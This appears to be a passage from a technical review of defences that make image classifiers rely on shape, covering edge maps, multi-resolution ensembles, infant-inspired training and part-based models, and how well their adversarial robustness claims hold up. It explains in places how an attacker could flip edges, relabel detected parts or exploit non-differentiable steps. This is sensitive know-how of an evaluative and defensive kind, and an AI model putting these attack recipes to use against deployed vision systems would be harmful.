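An edge map can protect high-contrast outlines from small perturbations, but low-contrast outlines remain vulnerable. Suppose a simple detector marks an edge wherever the brightness of two neighbouring pixels differs by at least 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 can raise one and lower the other, which changes the difference by up to 8. The outline of a white plate on a dark table, where the difference might be 150, is safe. But wherever the original difference is between 22 and 37, the attacker can decide whether the detector marks an edge. A grey cat on a grey sofa could lose part of its outline, and faint folds in the sofa could turn into contours.

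The detector can also magnify the change. Each point on a simple edge map is either on or off, so when a difference drops just below the threshold, from 30 to 29, the network's input at that point changes by its full range. Many detectors blur the picture first, which removes random speckle. Blurring does less to stop an attacker, who can brighten a whole strip along one side of a contour and darken a strip along the other. Much of that pattern remains after blurring.

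The on-off step also makes the defence hard to test, because PGD relies on derivatives and the step has no useful one. A GAN adds another long computation for the gradient to pass through, and a few false edges might cause it to generate a different object. A fair test would need the kind of smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against such defences.

Kihara and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their student network receives ordinary photographs and learns about edges only from its event-camera teacher. It did better under attack than students whose teachers had trained on colour, grey or black-and-white photographs. It also outperformed the ordinary network when the test photographs were reduced to black-and-white areas, edge drawings or silhouettes, though both networks got much worse.

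The black-and-white teacher also worked without colour or shading, so the event-camera student's advantage probably comes partly from edges. But none of these students had adversarial training. Without it, a network that resists very small changes can still fail against larger ones, as a vision transformer described below did.

### Combining several resolutions

A low-resolution copy of a picture keeps an object's overall shape but loses its fine texture. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines copies at several resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) divides the defence into three parts.

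For each of several sizes dᵢ, the defence shrinks the picture x to dᵢ by dᵢ pixels, adds random noise, enlarges the result to the original size and adds noise again:

xᵢ = upscale(downscale(x, dᵢ) + noise₁) + noise₂.

The network receives all these copies stacked together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's software also varies contrast and colour at random. The defence then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, instead of using only the last one. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions, because a single layer with an extreme score could dominate a simple average.

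The coarse copies remove some adversarial changes. If the program shrinks a picture from 224 pixels wide to 32, each pixel of the small copy is roughly the average of a block of 49 original pixels. A pattern that alternates like a chessboard almost cancels out within the block. But if the attacker raises all 49 values by four steps, the average also rises by four steps. The attacker therefore has to use blocky patterns instead of fine ones, and these also show up in the finer copies, so one change can affect several copies at once.

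Low resolution alone does not protect a network from adversarial attack, even though it forces the network to do without fine texture. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and ordinary networks trained on them are very easy to fool. An image of that size still has 3,072 values that an attacker can alter.

The design also makes attacks harder to run properly. The random noise and colour changes alter the gradient each time the attacker computes it, and CrossMax may pass a useful gradient to only some of the layers. An adaptive attack would average the gradient over many random versions of the picture and could replace CrossMax with a plain mean when computing gradients.

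### A training schedule based on infant vision

Newborn babies see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and some aspects of sight keep improving into adulthood. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this progression with the developmental visual diet (DVD), a method that changes only the training images. After training, the network receives ordinary, sharp photographs.

Tim Kietzmann, one of the senior researchers, said the team was convinced that networks lack robustness because they depend on texture, and that this dependence comes from how they are trained (Infobae, *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil*, 2026). The diet is therefore a direct attempt to apply the fourth premise.

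The team fitted smooth curves to published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. During training, the network's "age" increases with each pass through the data, and the program degrades the pictures in three ways to match human vision at that age.

Blur stands in for poor acuity. For a picture w pixels wide, the program applies a Gaussian blur of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · a),

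where a is acuity expressed as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20, which is hardly any blur.

For colour, the program mixes a grey version of the picture with the original:

Iₜ = (1 − Sₜ) · I_grey + Sₜ · I_colour.

Here t is the age in months, and Sₜ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

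Contrast takes more work. The program uses a Fourier transform to break the picture into wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, and measures the power of each. It then deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold,

Tₜ = P_max · β · (1 − Cₜ) / max(t/λ, 1),

and puts the picture back together from what remains. P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, Cₜ is human contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. In the version that the team tested most, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. At birth, the program therefore deletes patterns with less than about one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest, and by adulthood it deletes none.

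In that version, the age increases by two months with each pass, so it reaches 25 years after 150 of the 300 passes. In two other versions, it increases by one month and four months per pass. The team mostly used ResNet-50 but also trained other convolutional networks and vision transformers this way.

### Effects on shape bias and corrupted pictures

The diet raised shape bias from 34% to 90%, a little below the human score. Given the problems with the shape-bias score, the team was right to add another test, using pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a medieval village, together form the shape of an object like a bicycle or a cat. Networks trained on repainted photographs were poor at finding these hidden shapes, despite their high shape bias. Networks trained on the diet did much better and beat every other model tested, including large vision-language models.

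To find which part of the diet mattered, the team trained networks on every combination of the three changes. The contrast schedule alone produced as much shape bias as the full diet, which was unexpected because earlier work had mostly credited blur. The team argues that strong coarse patterns contain an object's structure, while weak ones contain little beyond uniform texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold removes only the weak ones.

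The order of the pictures also mattered. The network made fewer shape choices when the team shuffled the ages than when it kept them in their natural order.

The diet made the network much more accurate on corrupted pictures. The tests covered 16 kinds of degradation, four each of noise, blur, weather and loss of quality, at five levels. At the higher levels, the diet-trained network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as pixelation and compression. In a separate test with blurred objects and faces, its accuracy fell gradually as the blur increased, much like that of 20 human participants, while the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply.

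These gains exceed most of those from other shape-promoting methods, which often failed on noise. Some of the improvement on blur could come from practice, since the training images include blurred pictures, but they include no snow or random speckle. The contrast schedule again contributed the most. Training on blur alone helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather.

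These results suggest that a network first trained on pictures without faint patterns may learn to give such patterns little weight, and so lose less accuracy when noise adds more of them. The same training also favours shape, so it could produce both the higher shape bias and the better accuracy without one causing the other.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found benefits from a similar schedule in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, which trained networks on pictures that follow the development of infant vision. Shuffling or reversing the schedule made the networks less robust to corruptions. Both groups therefore found that starting with poor vision is better than seeing the same pictures in another order. Cai and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks.

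### The size of the attacks on the diet

Lu's team did run attacks, and the results look impressive. The table gives accuracy at the largest budget for each.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Developmental diet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 17% | 40% |
| Fast gradient method, a variant of it | 13% | 32% |
| PGD, many steps | 11% | 39% |

For PGD, however, the largest budget was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the common limit of 4/255 (about 0.0157) is nearly 16 times as large. The team probably used this scale, because it lists the budgets for its adversarially trained comparison networks as 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255, which make sense together only if they share a unit. Other common conventions would make the attack even smaller. For example, if the budget applied after the usual rescaling of ImageNet pictures, 0.001 would correspond to a change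 of only about 0.0002 in the original values.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so saving the attacked version of such a file in the same format, without resizing or compressing it, would round every value back to the original. The attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

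Networks can do fairly well against attacks this small without any emphasis on shape. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested a small transformer, ViT-S/16, with 40 steps of PGD at four budgets. Its accuracy was 77.6% without an attack and 55.4% at the smallest budget, apparently also 0.001. At the larger budgets it fell to 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0%. The diet's 39% comes from a different network and different training, so the two studies don't show which is more robust. But the transformer's decline shows that good accuracy at a tiny budget is a poor guide to accuracy at a larger one.

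The same study gives a reason to test the diet with AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.001, a second transformer, T2T-ViT-14, trailed ViT-S/16 by 18.3% under PGD but by 35.2% under AutoAttack. PGD can therefore miss much of a network's weakness even when the permitted changes are tiny.

The paper on the diet also reports results for "black-box attacks", but these were random noise. The diet network was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary one under the heaviest Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The heaviest Gaussian noise had a Euclidean size of 100, or about 66 of 255 steps per value on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. That is about 250 times the largest PGD budget. Such noise is a severe corruption, so the results belong with those for rain and blur. An earlier conference abstract by Lu and colleagues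 similarly used "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to Gaussian and uniform noise.

This usage affects the comparison with adversarial training. The team calls the diet a competitive alternative that needs less than a quarter of the computing time. The adversarially trained networks did well against the white-box attacks, as expected, but did worse than the diet network on random noise. They handled JPEG compression better but were no better, and often worse, on most other corruptions. The diet may well be the better choice for a camera that has to work in the rain, but the evidence still favours adversarial training for protection against an attacker.

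The PGD result is still some evidence of robustness. Once trained, the diet network is an ordinary network with no edge detector or random noise to spoil the gradient, so it has fewer ways to look robust by accident. PGD also did slightly more damage to it than the one-step attack did, as expected when gradients are usable. The averages come from three separate training runs. The diet therefore probably increases the smallest change needed to fool a network, at least for many pictures. The size of that increase is unknown, because a network that resists changes of a quarter of a step on 39% of photographs might resist changes of four steps on none.

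It is also uncertain whether shape causes the added resistance. The contrast schedule protected against these attacks better than blur or colour did, and it works by removing faint patterns, which an attacker limited to tiny changes has to use. Applying the contrast schedule to pictures cut into small, shuffled blocks could separate the two explanations. If the network still gained resistance without learning whole outlines, shape could not be the main cause.

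The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as Infobae reported in May 2026. Infobae's article includes the claim that the networks resist deliberate attacks, but not the size of those attacks. The most informative next step would be to run AutoAttack at 4/255 on two networks with the same adversarial training, only one of which was also trained on the diet. This would show whether shape-based training adds anything to the best available defence.

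### Whether adversarial training produces reliance on shape

No one has convincingly shown that any of these methods protects networks as well as adversarial training does. If adversarial training worked by making networks use shape, that would strongly support the holistic argument.

The usual cue-conflict score suggests that shape-based recognition might make classifiers more robust, since adversarial training gave the highest shape bias in a comparison by Kihara and colleagues. People also seem to share some of what robust networks learn. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and small photographs to generate images on which two networks disagreed. When only one network had adversarial training, people tended to agree with that network.

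When both networks were robust, however, the images they classified differently were often unrecognisable to people. Each network still confidently labelled these images as objects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks had learned to recognise outlines as people do.

More direct measures of shape also give little support. Most adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to shape than an ordinary network on REFINED-BIAS, and adversarial training barely changes the configural score. In the developmental diet study, an adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than networks trained on any version of the diet, and it was well below the human range. That network grouped the pictures of objects hidden in scenes mainly by scene, as an ordinary network does, whereas the diet networks grouped them by the hidden object.

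Adversarial training can raise shape bias simply by teaching a network to ignore fine textures. Many of these textures consist of faint differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can easily reverse. A network that ignores them will give fewer texture answers on cue-conflict images, which raises its shape bias even if it gives no more shape answers.

The main experiment by Reznik and colleagues is also relevant because they used images closer to natural ones. Each image on which two robust networks disagreed was a GAN-generated blend of two classes, such as golden retriever and container ship. People had unlimited time and also rated how sure they were.

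When the analysis accounted for how strongly each network favoured its answer and how confident people were, the two convolutional networks tended weakly to agree with people, but the two transformers did not. One of the transformers, Swin-L, was the most robust of the four networks to small changes, yet it was no closer to human judgement than ResNet-101, which was 20 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The images mixed the shapes and textures of both classes, so the experiment cannot show which cue caused the networks' errors.

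## Recognising objects by their parts

Edge maps, blur and repainted photographs encourage a network to use shape, but they do not teach it what an object consists of. A part-based model learns that a bird has a head, a torso, wings and legs, and it has to find these parts before it can name the bird. This is the most literal way to build the kind of recognition that proponents of the holistic argument attribute to people.

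### Recognition by components

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed the best-known version of the idea, the recognition-by-components theory, in 1987. In this theory, people first divide an object into its main components and then identify how these fit together in space (summarised in Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*).

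Biederman's components, which he called geons, are simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. A few dozen geons, joined in different ways, can describe very many objects. A mug is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, and moving the tube to the top turns the mug into a bucket.

The theory also has to explain how people identify a volume from a flat image that changes whenever they move. Lengths and angles in the image change with the viewpoint, but some properties of edges hardly do. A straight edge looks straight from every side, edges that meet at a corner still meet, and parallel edges usually stay close to parallel. A curved edge looks straight only from a few unusual positions, so an edge that looks straight probably is. A brick has straight edges that meet in threes, while a cylinder has curved edges at its ends, so people can tell them apart from almost any angle.

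Recognition should then be stable because it depends on differences of kind, such as straight versus curved, rather than exact measurements, and because it does not need the whole object. Biederman argued that two or three components in the right arrangement are usually enough, even if the rest of the object is hidden.

All this concerns changes of viewpoint, partly hidden objects and poor images. The theory assumes that the visual system has already found the edges, and finding edges is the step an attacker would try to disrupt in a machine.

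Engineers built part-based systems long before deep networks took over. They described each part by a template or by local features such as SIFT, and searched the picture for an arrangement with a high total score:

score = match of each part to its template + plausibility of the arrangement.

In deformable part models, a part may move away from its usual position, but the score falls as it moves further, so a mouth above the eyes lowers a face's score much more than a mouth that is slightly too low. According to Li and colleagues, these systems fell out of use because they were less accurate than deep networks. Modern versions keep the parts but use a deep network to find them.

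### ROCK: parts and rules about how they connect

In ROCK, the system Li and colleagues built, a segmentation network finds the parts by labelling regions of a picture instead of the whole picture. Fixed rules then check whether the parts connect as they should.

For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the network produces a grid of 28 by 28 locations. At each location it gives a probability for every part of every class, such as "bird head" or "cat leg", and one for background. The program then tests the classes one at a time. For "bird", it labels each location with its most probable bird part, unless background is at least as probable as all the bird parts combined. It keeps the largest connected patch of each part and discards smaller ones as likely mistakes.

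Two parts count as linked if their patches touch. Li and colleagues listed in advance the links that each class should have. For instance, a bird's torso should connect to its head and its legs. The score for class c is

S_c = Σ N_r · m_r · P_r / Σ N_r,

where both sums run over the rules for that class. N_r is the number of times link r occurs in the training pictures, m_r is 1 if the program finds the link and 0 if it does not, and P_r is the network's total confidence across the two linked parts. Suppose "bird" had only two rules, head with torso (seen 900 times in training) and torso with wing (seen 300 times). If the program finds the first link with a confidence of 80 and misses the wing, the score is

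(900 × 80 + 300 × 0) / 1,200 = 60.

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. These rules are a weak form of configural recognition, since they check which parts touch but not where, so a bird with its head attached under its belly would pass.

Li and colleagues trained ROCK and ordinary networks on two image datasets with labelled object parts, one with ten classes and one with 125. The table shows their accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training.

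| Test | ResNet-50 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, no attack | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Ten classes, 1/255 | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| Ten classes, 2/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| 125 classes, no attack | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| 125 classes, 0.5/255 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| 125 classes, 1/255 | 3.5% | 9.2% |

Parts made the classifier harder to fool at very small budgets, but little of the protection was left at 2/255, half the common limit.

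Li and colleagues removed elements of the design one at a time to find which helped, and attacked the resulting ten-class models with PGD at 1/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.5%, and a network that segmented whole objects without parts scored 14.4%. Adding parts raised the score to 19.4%, adding the rules to 27.5%, and weighting the rules by frequency to 28.2%. The largest gain therefore came from requiring the network to locate the object.

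ROCK does not need parts that people would name. In another experiment, a program divided objects from 45 classes into regions without human labels, and ROCK learned from those regions. Under PGD at 0.5/255, its accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 37.6% for human-labelled parts and 27.3% for ResNet-50. Without an attack, its accuracy was 61.0%, eight points lower than with human labels. Li and colleagues had also left out classes, such as snakes, for which the program found no sensible regions. Still, most of the added resistance evidently came from dividing objects up consistently rather than from human knowledge about parts.

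### Why ROCK may look stronger than it is

The number m_r jumps between 0 and 1. If an attacker erases the thin strip of neck that joins a bird's head to its torso, the link disappears and the score drops sharply. Thinning the neck without breaking it leaves m_r at 1, so the gradient doesn't show that the neck matters more than any other part of the bird. PGD could therefore miss an easy way to fool the system.

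Li and colleagues knew this and designed five adaptive attacks. Four target the segmentation network and try to make it produce, respectively, wrong part labels of any kind, the labels of a different picture, background everywhere, and a random label at each location. The fifth ignores m_r and attacks the rest of the score. None searches directly for the link that is easiest to break.

Several results suggest that stronger attacks exist. The most effective of the five attacks differed between settings. On the ten-class set at 1/255, it reduced ROCK's accuracy to 28.2%, but AutoAttack, using that attack's gradients, reduced it to 23.3%. Li and colleagues also report accuracy under the single most effective attack, and counting an image as wrong if any of the five succeeded would give a lower figure.

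Attacks that do not use the model's gradients show the same problem more clearly. SPSA, one such attack, estimates the gradient by making random changes and comparing the scores. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy under SPSA from 33.5% to 10.7%, but ROCK's only from 60.5% to 52.3%. This resembles a warning sign listed by Athalye and colleagues, that a larger budget does not help the attacker. RayS, which uses only the final label and therefore does not depend on smooth scores, reduced ROCK's accuracy to 22.5% at 4/255, so SPSA was missing adversarial examples that existed.

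Members of the same team later accepted the concern, writing in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that the non-differentiable step could have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness. The 8.1 points that ROCK gained from its rules are the most doubtful part of the result, because the rules contain that step.

Adversarial training makes the comparison less favourable to ROCK. With the standard method, ROCK scored 49.0% on the ten-class set under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 49.5% for ResNet-50. On 125 classes, ROCK led 28.1% to 25.5%. With a more elaborate training method, ROCK led by about five points on ten classes and nearly eight on 125, though the matching step could still hinder the attacks.

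### A small classifier that receives only the parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, kept the two stages but made every step differentiable. A segmentation network built on ResNet-50 turns the picture into masks, one for each part and one for the background. A very small network then classifies the object from the masks alone.

In one version, the program shrinks each mask to a grid of four by four cells. In the other, it summarises each part as five numbers: a confidence score, the position of the part's centre across and down the picture, and its spread in each direction. If p(h) is the share of a part's mask that lies in row h, its vertical centre and spread are

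c = Σ p(h) · h and σ = √( Σ p(h) · (h − c)² ),

and the horizontal values come from the columns in the same way. Unlike ROCK's rules, these numbers record where each part is, so the classifier can learn that a head usually sits above a torso.

Both stages train together on a combined loss,

L = (1 − w) · L_class + w · L_parts,

where w sets the weight on finding the parts correctly. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the models and a plain ResNet-50 on attacked pictures with a budget of 8/255, twice the usual limit on ImageNet. They used two training methods. One was standard adversarial training, and the other was TRADES, which has an adjustable setting that trades accuracy on ordinary pictures for robustness. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without an attack, then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

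| Training and model | ImageNet photographs, 11 broad classes | Street scenes, person or vehicle | PASCAL photographs, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 74.7%, 37.7% | 79.5%, 68.4% | 47.1%, 37.8% |
| Standard, five numbers per part | 86.5%, 39.2% | 94.2%, 69.9% | 52.2%, 38.5% |
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | 90.6%, 7.7% | 96.7%, 52.5% | 80.2%, 12.6% |
| TRADES, five numbers per part | 90.8%, 24.1% | 97.1%, 63.0% | 88.5%, 29.5% |

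With standard adversarial training, using parts barely changed accuracy under attack but raised ordinary accuracy by 5 to 15 points. This is partly because Sitawarin and colleagues tried several values of w and reported a model about as robust as the ResNet-50. With TRADES, they matched ordinary accuracy instead, and the part models were 10 to 17 points more accurate under attack. But the ResNet-50s in that comparison had lost most of their robustness in reaching high ordinary accuracy. In these tests, the part models had higher ordinary accuracy at a similar level of robustness, but using parts raised the best accuracy under attack by at most about two points.

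Sitawarin and colleagues also found that their models were more robust than ResNet-50 to corruptions and background changes, and relied less on texture. The background result is the easiest to explain, because the segmentation network has to separate the object from its surroundings before the classifier receives any input.

A part model learns from labels that mark where each part is in every picture, while an ordinary network learns only from the class name. This extra information gives the part model an advantage unrelated to how people see. A control trained on equally detailed labels that do not mark parts, such as outlines of whole objects, can show how much of the benefit comes from the parts themselves.

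### Part labels for every ImageNet class

Li and colleagues ran this control in their 2026 study. They also removed the main obstacle to testing part-based models at full scale, which was that earlier datasets covered at most 158 ImageNet classes, mostly animals. The new dataset, PartImageNet++, has 100 annotated photographs for each of the 1,000 classes and more than 400,000 part outlines. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on it. The lists of parts came from the Wikidata knowledge base or from volunteers, who were asked which parts seemed important. Some objects are hard to divide, so a flatworm counts as a single part.

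Annotating all 1.3 million training photographs by hand would have cost too much, so Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on a hand-annotated subset and used it to label the rest. Since they already knew each photograph's class, they could rule out impossible parts, such as a bird's head in a picture of a cat.

Their classifier, the multi-scale part-supervised model, is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra branches attached during training. The branches take the network's internal features at three resolutions (grids of 28, 14 and 7 locations a side) and have to predict the part masks from them. The total loss is

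L = L_class + λ · L_parts,

with λ set to 1. After training, Li and colleagues discard the branches, leaving a standard ResNet-50 that outputs a class and no parts. An attacker can follow its gradients as in any other network, so the test avoids ROCK's problem. But nothing requires the finished network to use parts in its decision. The experiment asks whether learning about parts leaves a network with better features.

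All the networks in the next table were adversarially trained at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, and the last column uses a Euclidean budget of 2.

| Labels used besides the class | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | Euclidean budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Parts, by hand and by machine | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% | 24.3% |
| Parts, by hand only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% | not reported |
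| Outlines of whole objects | 67.5% | 37.3% | not reported | 23.6% |

Part labels raised accuracy at 4/255 by one point. The test used 10,000 photographs, so each accuracy near 39% has a sampling error of about one point either way, although comparing networks on the same photographs reduces the uncertainty in the difference. The gain of 2.7 points under the Euclidean budget is less likely to be due to sampling error. Outlines of whole objects gave two of those 2.7 points, so most of that gain did not require parts, although outlines did not help at 4/255.

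Without any part labels, the network's accuracy at 4/255 was 38.1%. Using only the hand-drawn masks lowered it to 33.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted the annotated photographs, which are less than a tenth of the training set. Accuracy was 36.9% with part labels at only the lowest resolution, and the same when they removed the connections that pass information from the coarse branches to the finer ones. A two-stage design like that of Sitawarin and colleagues scored 38.7% but needed more than twice as many weights.

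Improving ordinary training gave a larger gain than adding parts did. The best earlier ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 36.6% at 4/255, and an improved training recipe raised this to 38.1% before they added any part labels. Swin-L, a much larger network with no part labels, reached 62.3% in the results described earlier.

### Unfamiliar images and human errors

Recognition by components should help most on unfamiliar images, because a sketch of a bird still has a head, wings and legs. Li and colleagues tested this with and without adversarial training.

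| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, with parts | Adversarial | Adversarial, with parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, 15 types | 40.8% | 42.1% | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| Repainted photographs | 6.9% | 7.4% | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Hard natural photographs | 6.9% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Distorted and restyled pictures | 53.5% | 53.9% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
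| Agreement with human errors | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.252 | 0.261 |

Part labels improved nearly every figure, but by no more than 1.5 points. The result for sketches fits the theory least well, because part labels made no difference there after ordinary training. On corrupted photographs, the largest gain was on pixelated ones, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to 52.9%. The part-trained network did slightly worse on a few corruptions, including zoom blur.

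Adversarial training had much larger effects, some of them harmful. It reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 53.8% to 10.8%, and part labels recovered only about one percentage point of that loss. ROCK gave similar results on its own 125 classes. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on corrupted pictures averaged 40.4%, compared with 38.2% for a classifier with nearly the same network design and 35.8% for a standard ResNet-50.

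The last row of the table measures whether a network and people fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy alone would predict. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance. Li and colleagues say the rise in this score supports the view that part-based reasoning reflects how people see. But part labels raised it by only 0.009, with or without adversarial training, while adversarial training raised it by 0.057. If a score that small shows human-like recognition, most of it came from adversarial training, which uses no information about parts.

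### Attacking the part detector

A classifier that recognises birds by their heads and wings still relies on a deep network to detect those parts. An attacker can fool the classifier by making that network find the wrong parts.

Sitawarin and colleagues' adversarially trained models labelled more than 80% of pixels correctly on clean images and about 70% on attacked ones. When an attack succeeded, the models labelled most of the object's pixels as parts of the wrong class, but the outlines of the parts and the boundary with the background stayed roughly correct. The researchers suggest that the models had learned shapes that are hard to manipulate, and that this might explain their added robustness. But an attacker can change the parts' labels without changing their shapes. If a dog's head, torso and legs keep their outlines but are labelled as a cat's, the classifier receives a well-formed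 set of cat parts.

Checking the parts against the label does not solve this either. Sitawarin and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Freitas and colleagues that extracts an object's parts and treats the picture as an attack if those parts do not fit the predicted class. Freitas and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about the check. Such an attacker would try to make the system produce a wrong label and wrong parts that match it.

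If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, they can change the head, torso and legs by the full amount at once. Fooling separate detectors for these parts is therefore not necessarily harder than fooling one classifier, as it would be if the attacker had to divide a fixed amount of change among them. Needing several parts helps only to the extent that each part is hard to disguise, or that the changes needed for different parts interfere with each other.

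### Capsules, compositional networks and hidden objects

Capsule networks were an attempt to build parts and their arrangement into the network without anyone labelling them. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that can represent whether a part is present and its position, size and orientation. The capsules for parts such as an eye and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and if their predictions agree, the capsule for "face" becomes active. A scrambled face should not activate it, because the predictions conflict.

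Capsule networks were designed to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts, and some researchers hoped they would also resist attack. In the ROCK paper, Li and colleagues cite studies by Michels and colleagues (2019) and by Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) that found capsule networks no more resistant than conventional networks. This is not surprising, since an attacker can adjust the pixels until the parts all indicate the wrong object. Li and colleagues add that capsule networks are hard to scale up to collections like ImageNet.

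Compositional networks have a better record, on a different problem. Their designers wanted to recognise objects that something else partly covers. These networks compare the features at each position of the picture with those expected for a class, and they also allow for the possibility that an unrelated object is in the way:

score for class c = Σ over positions of max( fit to class c, fit to "something in the way" ).

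Suppose a car covers 20 of the 100 positions that a bicycle occupies. If each covered position could subtract 50 points for fitting a bicycle badly, the bicycle could lose 1,000 points. If each is instead treated as "something in the way" and subtracts only 5 points, the bicycle loses 100, and it can still be recognised from its visible wheel and handlebars. This illustrates Biederman's point that a few components are enough to recognise an object.

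ROCK's weighting has a similar purpose. Li and colleagues gave less weight to links that occur rarely in training, partly because some parts, such as a cat's legs, are often hidden in photographs. However, a lamp post in front of a dog can cut the torso in two, and under its rules ROCK then keeps only the larger piece, which may no longer touch the head.

A hostile patch can hide part of an object, as another object in front of it would, but an attacker chooses what is on the patch. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tested compositional networks against patch attacks by opponents who could not see inside the network. The compositional networks withstood the attacks better than an adversarially trained network, without needing adversarial training themselves. However, they were much less accurate at telling similar classes apart. Fine-tuning the parts raised accuracy by nearly 15 points,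 to 75.9%, and combining the result with a standard network raised it to 93%, about the level of the standard network alone. Both steps reduced robustness, the second more than the first.

These attackers had no access to gradients, so the results do not show how well compositional networks would withstand an adaptive white-box attack. There is still good reason to expect some protection, because each position can subtract only a limited amount from a class's score. Certified patch defences rely on similar reasoning. Like those defences, the limit does little against faint changes to every pixel, which can make each position fit the wrong class slightly better without looking like an occlusion.

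## Invariance and the errors it creates

Edge maps, part detectors and repainted training photographs are all meant to keep a classifier's answer the same while the picture changes. A classifier f is invariant to a change T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x, and sensitive to T otherwise. Whether invariance is a strength, as advocates of holistic recognition claim, depends on the change and the task. For example, a classifier should give the same answer when a cup is turned upside down, but not when a 6 is, because the 6 becomes a 9.

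### Two ways to fail

Let O(x) be the label that people give to a picture x. Suppose a classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = O(x), and someone then changes x into x*. The classifier can go wrong by being too sensitive or too invariant:

- excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)
- excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

The adversarial attacks described so far exploit excessive sensitivity. An attacker can also exploit excessive invariance by changing a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, while the classifier still labels it "cat".

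*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every picture to the same class. This classifier is useless, but no change to a picture can alter its output, so by the usual test it is perfectly robust on the pictures it gets right.

### What a network can ignore

An ordinary network discards information from one layer to the next, and it is hard to find out what has gone. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, got around this by building a network that can also run backwards, so that it loses nothing. Its output contains as many numbers as the picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of them are the class scores, z_s, which determine the answer. The rest, z_n, have no effect on the answer. Jacobsen and colleagues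 combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s of the first picture, z_n of the second picture).

The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. Almost any visible content could be paired with almost any set of scores. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19. ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, but a gradient search found similar close matches for it.

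Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, because once a few features predict the label well, using others hardly reduces it further. To demonstrate this, they added to each MNIST training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. The digits kept their shapes, but a ResNet relied on the pixel, which was easier to use. It made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. When a background texture revealed the class in training and the test backgrounds were random, the error rate was 87.8%.

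They also proposed a remedy in which a second classifier learns to predict the class from z_n while the main network learns to prevent this, which pushes all the information about the class into z_s. This reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% when the pixel was missing, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures.

The experiment helps explain why a network might not learn to use an object's overall shape. But if a network could classify its training pictures by shape alone, training would do just as little to make it learn about colour or surface. Encouraging networks to use shape may therefore make them insensitive to those features instead.

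### When a permitted change alters the object

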